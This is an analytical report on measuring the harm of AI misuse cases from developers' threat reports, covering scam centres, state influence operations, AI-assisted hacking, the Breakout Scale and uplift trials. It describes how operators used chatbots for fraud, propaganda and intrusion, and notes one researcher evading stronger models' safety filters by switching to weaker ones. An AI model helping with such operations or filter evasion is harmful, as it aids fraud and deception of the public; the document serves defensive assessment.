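# Estimating the Counterfactual Harm of AI Misuse Incidents

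## What developers report about misuse and what they leave out

A threat report is an AI developer's published account of misuse that it found on its own service. The misuse is usually part of a larger enterprise in which a chatbot is one of several tools. Scam centres use chatbots to translate messages to their victims, and hackers use them to break into company networks. Governments and their contractors use chatbots in influence operations, which are efforts to shift public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. The developer bans the accounts, then writes up the case so that governments, other companies and the public can recognise similar activity elsewhere.

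Threat reports are among the few public records of how people deliberately misuse AI models. But developers seldom estimate any of the three quantities needed to judge how serious a case was: how much harm the operation did, how much of that harm the model added, and how much harm the ban prevented.

### How the practice grew

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024, according to its February notice *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). In May 2024, its *Threat Intel Report* (2024) described five influence operations. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI saw no sign that its services had meaningfully increased the audience of any of them. It nicknamed the Israeli operation, run by the company STOIC, "Zero Zeno", partly because its campaigns drew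 so little engagement. In October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January.

The 2025 reports covered a wider range of misuse. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes, and a likely "task scam" from Cambodia, in which victims pay to unlock earnings that do not exist. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published reports in March, August and November of that year. Its next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs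 to copy its abilities).

OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. They bring the number of covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years to 30, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an article from Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

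### What a case entry contains

Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps in its team's work on misuse, none of which is estimating the damage. Investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the actor was doing, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve the company's safeguards, and share the findings with governments and partners.

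The published entries follow a similar format. OpenAI's full report for February 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, sorts its scam cases under four headings: actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. In the case OpenAI named "Date Bait", the actor was a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer, very likely in Cambodia. The group bought social media ads for a fictitious escort service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist directed the men to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". The group also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports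 that gave a "kill" value for every target.

OpenAI's entry on the scam is detailed, but only four sentences, under the impact heading, cover the harm. The scammers' own inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. The entry gives no start date, so the total could vary widely. Taking in $2,000 a day for three months comes to $180,000, while $9,000 a day for a year comes to about $3.3 million. One of the few exact sums in the entry comes from a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is nearer $1,200.

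Entries on hacking give more detail about the victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from what may have been 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building an automated detector for this kind of activity, and gave partners technical indicators, which are traces such as network addresses or Telegram group numbers that other defenders can use to recognise the same actor. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had received a demand in that range and met it, the criminal would have collected between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. If none had paid, the harm would consist of exposed records and the cost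 of cleaning up, for which there is no figure either.

Developers' usual evidence on influence operations is a count of views and followers. An instalment of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) revisited an operation the company had first reported a year earlier, and counted 172 followers for its main X account and some 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported low view counts for most posts and 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of the operation's Telegram channels. It then graded the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content spread. These counts measure exposure carefully, but neither report has data on how many viewers believed what they saw or acted on it.

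Developers also report little about what the actor would have done without the model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, likely in China, that had used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI noted the irony of their choosing an American model when Chinese strategy favours locally run Chinese ones, and wrote that it could not determine why they had. Without the reason, nobody can work out what the operators would have used instead. The February report contains rare evidence of what an actor did without the model. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

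It is just as hard to tell from the reports what a ban stopped. The accounts that OpenAI banned in August had been promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a website full of copied articles. The institute has since disputed press coverage of the case. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute kept its website up and continued publishing after OpenAI's report.

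### Why the developer sees so little of the outcome

Developers leave these things out less because they are reluctant to share them than because they can't observe them. Before an operation does much harm, it has to produce content, distribute it, get people to look at it, and get some of them to respond by sending money or changing their minds. A developer's logs record the production stage and whatever the operators paste into the chat. Investigators can also search public platforms for posts that match the model's output, which gives them view counts. Other parties hold the evidence of what happens after that. The "Date Bait" victims, for example, talked to the scammers on Telegram and paid by bank transfer or digital wallet, so the payment companies, the police and the victims themselves hold the records of their losses.

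Even at the production stage, developers see only part of an operation's work. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In the Burke Institute case, ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the website but did not write the articles on it. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

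An analyst also cannot infer the effect from the content. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described posts from a single AI-generated batch, some of which drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, which prompt logs do not record.

Developers can see more of an operation when its operators use the model for their paperwork. In the Russian case of October 2026, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", the operators mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors about a campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In one report, they claimed to have posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A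 Peruvian outlet did report such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has come across.

Paperwork of this sort is still poor evidence, because people reporting to a boss have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The Russian operators also took credit for events they had no part in, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The Lima story is better supported than the rest because newspapers covered the event independently.

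ChatGPT produced some of the "Dark Clark" campaign's material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the campaign's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But the model mostly wrote memos that the public never saw. The operation with the widest reach of any OpenAI has reported may therefore owe little of that reach to ChatGPT, and a single word such as "impact" doesn't distinguish the operation's reach from the model's contribution to it.

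### Three measures of harm

Harm here means the difference between two outcomes over the same period. Realized harm is the harm an operation did before it ended, whatever tools it used, compared with a world in which the operation never took place. Model contribution is realized harm minus the harm the same actor would have done without the model. Prevented harm is the further harm the operation would have done if the developer had not stepped in. The last two each depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one stated thing had been different.

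Suppose a scam collects $200,000 in one year before the developer bans the accounts, and nothing afterwards. Without the model, the scammers would have collected $150,000 that year by other means. If the developer had not banned them, they would have collected $500,000.

| Measure | Outcomes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | What happened, minus no scam at all | $200,000 − $0 = $200,000 |
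| Model contribution | What happened, minus the same scammers without the model | $200,000 − $150,000 = $50,000 |
| Prevented harm | No ban, minus what happened | $500,000 − $200,000 = $300,000 |

A journalist could truthfully call this a $200,000 fraud run with the help of AI. A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the AI accounted for a quarter of it, and the developer could claim to have saved the public $300,000. The $50,000 the model contributed and the $300,000 the ban prevented add up to $350,000, which is the harm the model would have added had nobody intervened ($500,000 with the model minus $150,000 without it). In this example, the ban stopped most of the extra harm the model made possible.

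The measures can also rank cases differently. Suppose a second scam takes $80,000 in the year. Without the model it would have taken nothing, because the scammers could not write the victims' language. It was about to shut down anyway, so without a ban it would have taken only $90,000. Its realized harm is less than half that of the first scam and its prevented harm is only $10,000, but its model contribution, $80,000, is larger than the first scam's.

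The model's contribution can even be negative. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operators' use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. If the first scammers would have gone unnoticed without the model and taken $260,000, the model's contribution would be minus $60,000. Prevented harm shrinks if the ban just moves the scammers to another tool. If they take another $100,000 with that tool before the end of the year, the total rises to $300,000 and the ban has prevented $200,000.

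Of the three, only realized harm is countable in principle, since investigators could find the victims and add up their losses. The other two require estimating events that never took place. Influence operations pose a further problem because there is no agreed unit for measuring the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

### Related terms and the four views

Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to do harm from using the model. It differs from model contribution because an actor may gain ability and do nothing with it. Developers do not always distinguish the two. In its September 2026 report, for example, Anthropic uses "uplift" both for a boost in capability and for the extra harm done with AI.

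The baseline is the alternative against which one measures uplift, such as no AI, older AI or the best other model available. The choice of baseline can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the $150,000 in the example is what the scammers would have taken with no AI, and a rival chatbot would have brought them $190,000. Changing the baseline from no AI to the rival then reduces the model's contribution from $50,000 to $10,000.

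Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, given the other tools and models that already exist. It covers future use by anyone who might use the model, while model contribution concerns one actor's past use.

A base rate is how often something happens in a whole population, such as cases of misuse per million accounts or fraud losses per year. OpenAI's count of thirty influence operations in two and a half years covers only those it found and chose to publish. Converting that count to a base rate requires the number of users and the share of operations that went undetected.

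There are four views on why an incident matters, and which of these numbers is worth estimating depends on the view one takes. The first is that an incident matters for the harm it did, whatever tools the actor used. The second is that it matters for the harm the model added, so harm the actor would have done anyway doesn't count. The third is that it matters as a warning, so even an operation that failed completely can be important if the actor carried out some of the steps that lead to severe harm. The fourth is that harm done with a developer's model counts even if it would have happened anyway, because the developer's product had a part in it.

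## The view that an incident matters for the harm it did

On this view, an incident is as serious as the harm it did, measured by the money victims lost, or by the audience an operation reached and what that audience did afterward. It doesn't matter how cleverly the actor used the model or how much text the model produced.

One reason to judge incidents by the harm they did is that outsiders can check outcomes. In October 2024, OpenAI gave a Russian operation it called "Stop News" a middling grade for impact, largely because some British websites seemed to have entered "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. A year later, in *Operation “Stop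 News”* (2025), OpenAI lowered the grade. Outsiders would find it much harder to correct an estimate of what the operators would have done without ChatGPT, because they would have nothing like the websites to inspect.

Looking at outcomes also guards against exaggeration. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a network of about 70 fake news websites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for readers on six continents. Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with the articles, so judging the network by its size could overstate its influence. Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), in a Carnegie Endowment guide for people who investigate influence operations, warn that exaggerated conclusions can lead to false alarms, botched policy and wasted resources.

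Treating a failed operation as a success can help it succeed, because alarmed press coverage gives the operators an audience they could not find themselves. For this reason, Ben Nimmo, who wrote a chapter of the guide, advises investigators to publish an assessment of an operation's reach along with their findings. Governments also need to know which operations had an effect before they decide how to respond. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that good policy is extremely hard to develop without a way to measure the technology's material impacts.

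### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI graded "Stop News" on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020 while he was director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. He wanted investigators to be able to grade an operation while it was still running. According to Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, the summary of his original paper, he therefore used only evidence that is available as soon as a post appears and that others can verify.

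An investigator using the scale counts the communities that have seen the content and the platforms that carry it. In his 2022 chapter, Nimmo defines a community as a group of like-minded people who get their content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. A platform can be a social network, a newspaper, a celebrity's public statements or, in rare cases, a physical event.

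| Category | Criterion | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform and one community | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without spread beyond the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without engagement from real users |
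| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in several countries began to share its content in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify the content | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked online |
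| Six | A direct effect on events, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

The categories depend on whether an operation's claims move between audiences, not on audience size. A hyperpartisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One as long as its posts reach only people who already agree with it. An operation can move up to Category Four when a newspaper reports its claims, even without endorsing them, because the article brings them to new readers. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a candidate's remark sets off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who don't follow the news.

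Category Six can include operations that had no real effect. In the 2020 version, a call for violence was enough to put an operation there. In 2022 Nimmo required either a real effect or a credible risk of one, meaning that the operators show in specific detail that they intend to cause it and appear able to. An operation that calls on two hostile groups to protest at the same place and time would qualify even if nobody came.

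Nimmo recommends grading individual moments in long campaigns. Spamouflage spent most of its time in Category Two, with videos that only its own accounts shared. Then Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of them to 1.7 million followers, which made that moment a Category Five.

### The grades in practice

According to Dark Reading, none of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above Category Two. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating in October 2026, to the Russian "Dark Clark" operation in Latin America. The operation arguably could have been rated Category Six. One of Nimmo's examples of that category is a member of parliament who calls for a ban on an organisation because of a false story. After the Bandera event in Lima, a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban, which is similar, although it was aimed at individuals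 and the event did take place. Even so, an operation's grade can clearly depend on one politician's remark.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a case at the other end. One of the two likely Chinese groups from OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to make short comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology, which fake accounts then posted on X. Related accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI graded the activity Category One because it stayed on one platform and most posts drew little or no engagement. The magazine PC Gamer wrote that the efforts had achieved "basically nothing".

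OpenAI still considered the case worrying because it resembled earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth mining companies in competing countries. Someone who judges incidents strictly by their outcomes would ignore that resemblance.

Anthropic graded eight of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The Category One case involved a Kenyan operator who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets praising the energy minister and mocking the opposition. Anthropic relied on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to trace what happened after the content was posted.

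The network of 70 news sites received a Breakout grade of Two. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that apparently changed its politics to suit each client. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 fake commenters amplified the articles. Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread beyond these accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles. The French sites carried about 90 times as many, but a Breakout grade depends on who published and shared the articles, not on how many there were.

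A Malaysian election platform, which Anthropic linked to the Istanbul technology company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, was also rated Two. Its operators used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. Anthropic found activity on several platforms but no sign that it had reached communities of real users.

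The Bangladeshi operation's grade of Three is hard to reconcile with Nimmo's definitions. A single operator, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that produced invented news in fixed batches, with a total of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The operator wanted to turn them into livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic justified the grade by noting that matching videos had appeared on multiple channels and accounts across these platforms, but it found no evidence that the content had reached a wider audience outside those accounts.

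Category Three requires several communities as well as several platforms. Rural supporters of one party who watch similar channels look like a single community in Nimmo's sense, however many channels there are. Anthropic's grade would be right if the channels had different owners and separate audiences who had picked up the videos independently, but Anthropic does not report that. On the published evidence, the operation belongs in Category Two.

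OpenAI applied the stricter reading to its own cases. It moved "Stop News" down to Two because the operation used several platforms but had not broken out significantly into authentic communities. It placed the Burke Institute campaign at the "lower end" of Three because there were some signs of authentic audiences. Anthropic applied the same test to its Malaysia case, but apparently not to a case it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which it rated Three while citing only activity across several social media platforms.

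Anthropic gave the operation in the Central African Republic a Four, the highest of its grades. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local station. Anthropic cited the station's daily broadcasts and the material's pickup on Telegram and by local news outlets. The broadcasts are weak grounds for a Four, because researchers at All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station. Airing material on a friendly station does not take it beyond the operation's own audience. Anthropic gave only a Two to an exiled Iranian opposition group that used its own television and radio channels. The local outlets' coverage is better evidence for the Four, if the outlets were independent and reported the claims uncritically.

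Even so, a friendly radio station may reach more people than a post that spreads between small online communities. Anthropic found that operations backed by state media had the widest authentic reach. The one case it did not grade involved staff and contractors of Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT, who used Claude as a news desk. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, while other text was broadcast on air. The Breakout Scale suits this case poorly because the operators had an audience from the start.

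### Measuring harm from fraud

For fraud, the equivalent measures are the number of victims, the money they lost and the distress they suffered, and all three matter. A scam that takes $100 from each of 1,000 people probably does a very different amount of harm from one that takes $100,000 in retirement savings from a single person, even though the total loss is the same.

Developers rarely have these figures, and even the number of victims can be unclear. OpenAI's February 2026 report introduces the "Date Bait" scam as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its paragraph on impact refers to hundreds of targets at a time, who may not all have paid. The amounts in the scammers' daily reports don't show what victims lost either, because each "kill" value was an estimate of what the scammers might extract rather than what they received.

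OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish how many people paid "Date Bait", so better data on that would narrow the estimate of the average loss. If the operation took $3,000 a day and had 300 paying victims a month, the average loss was about $300. If only 30 of the targets paid, the average was about $3,000.

Distress leaves even less trace in a developer's logs. In a scam OpenAI named "False Witness", the operators posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud, and charged them upfront fees. The scammers' messages suggested that each victim lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. The FBI warned that the scheme exploited victims' emotional state and their desire to recover their money quickly, and that it particularly targeted the elderly. A second loss may hurt such people far more than the sum suggests, but only the victims could tell an investigator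 how much.

### Spread without effect, and effect without spread

The Breakout Scale measures how far content travelled, not how it affected the people who saw it. Nimmo accepts this and calls what he measures "potential impact". Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that analysts don't have to measure changes in people's behaviour.

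EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six frameworks. It distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from views and shares, from effective impact, which is an actual change in attitudes or actions. Measuring effective impact is expensive because it often requires research on human subjects. Only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index came with clear instructions for measurement, and both rely mainly on evidence of reach.

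Nimmo defends the scale by arguing that content can't influence people who never see it. A One is therefore good evidence that an operation failed, but a Five shows only that it had the chance to succeed. How often exposure changes anyone's mind has to be studied separately. The grades are also only ranks, so an analyst can't add them up across operations or say that a Four did twice the harm of a Two.

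The defence works less well for operations that need only a few viewers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral and misses those that work by building relationships or joining communities. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2025 about a network of fake personas it had disrupted.

Two of its later cases support this. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin, the exiled Iranian group that received a Two, cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude study roughly 8,400 of his posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The harm to each deceived contact does not depend on how many other people saw the messages.

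The case linked to the United Arab Emirates had an even narrower audience. The operator wrote testimony for two speakers to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Anthropic's summary of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case entry Anthropic says it could not confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience. Recordings of the session could settle whether the two people spoke. The harm, however, depends on whether they swayed any diplomats, and a count of platforms is little help in judging that.

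These cases are a reason to choose a better measure of outcomes rather than stop using one. In the case of the cloned activist, an investigator could count the people deceived and find out what they revealed or did as a result.

### Outcomes cut short by a ban

A low grade can mean that an operation was ineffective or that the developer caught it early. Anthropic says it disrupted the French network before the network could build an authentic audience. If that is right, ranking incidents by their outcomes will make the ones that developers stopped most effectively look the least important.

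Statisticians call this problem censoring. When a patient leaves a medical trial after two years, the researchers know the patient survived at least that long but not how much longer. Likewise, when an operation is banned, investigators know only the harm it did up to that date, which is a minimum for the harm it would have done without the ban.

The minimum can be far too low when most of the harm comes from rare breakthroughs. Suppose an operation has a 2% chance each month of reaching Category Five. It has about a 94% chance of not reaching it in the first three months, so a quiet start is almost no evidence of how it will do later. Over five years, it has about a 70% chance of at least one breakthrough. Secondary Infektion roughly followed this pattern. It had a long run of failures before Corbyn presented its documents a few weeks ahead of an election.

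People who judge incidents by outcomes can reply that the grade describes what happened, and that a successful defence should be credited separately, as prevented harm. This is fair as long as nobody uses the grades to predict what similar operations would do if left alone. EU DisinfoLab notes that most frameworks measure only the campaign and neglect the effect of countermeasures, so prevented harm tends to go unrecorded.

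Dates help to separate the two explanations. The French network's sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. The network therefore had at least eleven weeks to find readers and largely failed, which suggests that the operation was weak and that Anthropic's vigilance was only part of the reason. The Malaysian operators registered their news site's domain on 10 May 2026, less than four months before the end of the period the report covers, so it is more plausible that Anthropic caught that site before it could grow.

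Checking on an operation after a ban also helps, since banning its chatbot accounts does not remove its websites or channels. "Stop News" carried on after OpenAI first exposed it. By August 2025, no post on its main X account had more than four retweets, and its most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views. OpenAI had intervened again by then, so these figures don't show how the operation would have done undisturbed. But nothing in the extra year suggested that the first intervention had stopped an operation that was about to succeed. Developers could make such comparisons routine by publishing each operation's start date and ban date beside its grade, then grading it again a year later.

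### Figures from the actor's own dashboard

Operators have as much reason to exaggerate to clients as to their superiors. BBS sold the Malaysian platform to clients as "military-grade", and the platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account. But its operators could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and in one request they asked for a million for the prime minister's account. Even accurate dashboards would therefore have counted the platform's own fake activity.

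Anthropic said that it could not verify the figures and kept the grade at Two. The outcome-based view should work this way, giving no weight to a claim of success until someone finds independent evidence of it. In fraud cases, however, the scammers' own records may be all the developer has, and ignoring them would mean recording no harm at all. It is better to report such figures as unverified and look for a second source.

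In the "False Witness" scam, the scammers told victims to pay in cryptocurrency and send screenshots of the confirmations. Many cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, so a developer that found a wallet address in the chats could add up the payments to it. This total would not depend on the scammers' own claims, though it might miss payments to other wallets or include money unrelated to the scam. OpenAI's entry gives no such figure.

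## The view that an incident matters for what the model added

On this view, only the harm the model added counts. The scam in the earlier example took $200,000, of which the model added $50,000. Withholding the model would not have prevented the other $150,000 in losses.

The main argument for this marginal standard is that a developer controls only its own contribution. It can decide what its model will do, who may use it and how closely to monitor them, but it can't stop people from running scams. A developer that ranked incidents by total harm might put most of its effort into large operations that barely needed the model, and neglect a small one that could not have existed without it. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT partly to organise schedules, allocate desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. The centre may have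 taken a great deal of money, but refusing to help with those tasks would have saved few victims.

Restrictions also burden honest users. OpenAI puts a meaningful share of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may or may not be innocent. Whether to make such requests harder for everyone depends on how much they help criminals, which is difficult to judge from total harm.

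In much reported misuse, AI seems to speed up old methods. OpenAI wrote that all the scam operations it had banned so far in 2025 used AI primarily for scale and efficiency, typically to translate, write messages and create social media content. A group of Chinese-language hackers used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails and debug their tools. They probably made fewer language errors and wrote routine code faster. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them, or the two other hacking groups in its report, abilities beyond what public sources offered.

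An operation that uses only familiar techniques can still do far more damage if a model lets it attempt more attacks. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique, but that the economics had changed, with single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel, which would previously have taken a team. Even when the methods are old, the extra harm still has to be estimated.

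### Where the argument came from

The marginal argument took its current form in a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access. Critics therefore worried about misuse, but they often didn't compare it with what people could already do without open models.

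*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for making that comparison. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of additional risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, an open model that repeats information already on Wikipedia about a pathogen adds little risk, and a spam filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

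The argument involved a choice of comparison from the start. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarises an earlier brief by members of the same group. They suggested measuring marginal risk against either closed models or pre-existing technologies, and the two comparisons can give very different results.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. They stressed that these studies were insufficient to show an increase in risk, but not necessarily wrong. In their own analysis of two threats, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because users could adapt open models to depict a specific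 person and easily remove any guardrails. The marginal standard can therefore count against a developer as well as in its favour.

The finding on software vulnerabilities no longer reflects what AI can do. Anthropic's 2026 report describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

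Kapoor and colleagues wrote about whether to release a model, and they noted that their framework did not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen threats. An analyst of a past incident makes the same comparison between harm with and without the model, but for one actor. The three main sources of evidence on what the model added are controlled trials, case files and risk models.

### Controlled trials

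The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends three conditions: people working without AI but with search engines and other ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

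Vaccaro and colleagues mainly measure uplift with a ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with AI. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible.

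Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on such a task predict results on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a ratio of 5. They warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. To support a claim of safety, researchers should set limits in advance and test whether the effect falls within them.

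Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The chatbots were leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

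Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

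The trial can't show that the chatbots made no difference, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the upper limit of 2.62 is well below 5, so the results count against a fivefold uplift for novices using those models. The results also suggest that completion is a crude measure. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and people who get further may be more likely to succeed if they have more time.

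### Judgement from case evidence

Investigators of a real incident have no control group. Anthropic considers uplift in terms of "speed, scale, and depth" and tries to judge how AI changed each. In one case linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, an intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens across more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

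These figures describe only what happened with AI. For the case without AI, we have Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would once have needed many skilled people. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish what the operator would have done. They might have hired a team, attacked fewer companies or given up, and the model's contribution would be different in each case.

An investigator can sometimes make the comparison more concrete. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio whose fake dating profiles, run by Claude, sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If a paid worker can send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed roughly 170 workers to send as many in that time. It already paid people to handle video calls, so its wage rates would help show whether hiring that many more would have been profitable.

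Evidence from a case can suggest that uplift was low, as in Anthropic's assessment of an avian influenza researcher. The researcher, who was outside the countries Anthropic serves, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting the virus to mammals. Safety filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic examined the exchanges and estimated that the help was "primarily clerical".

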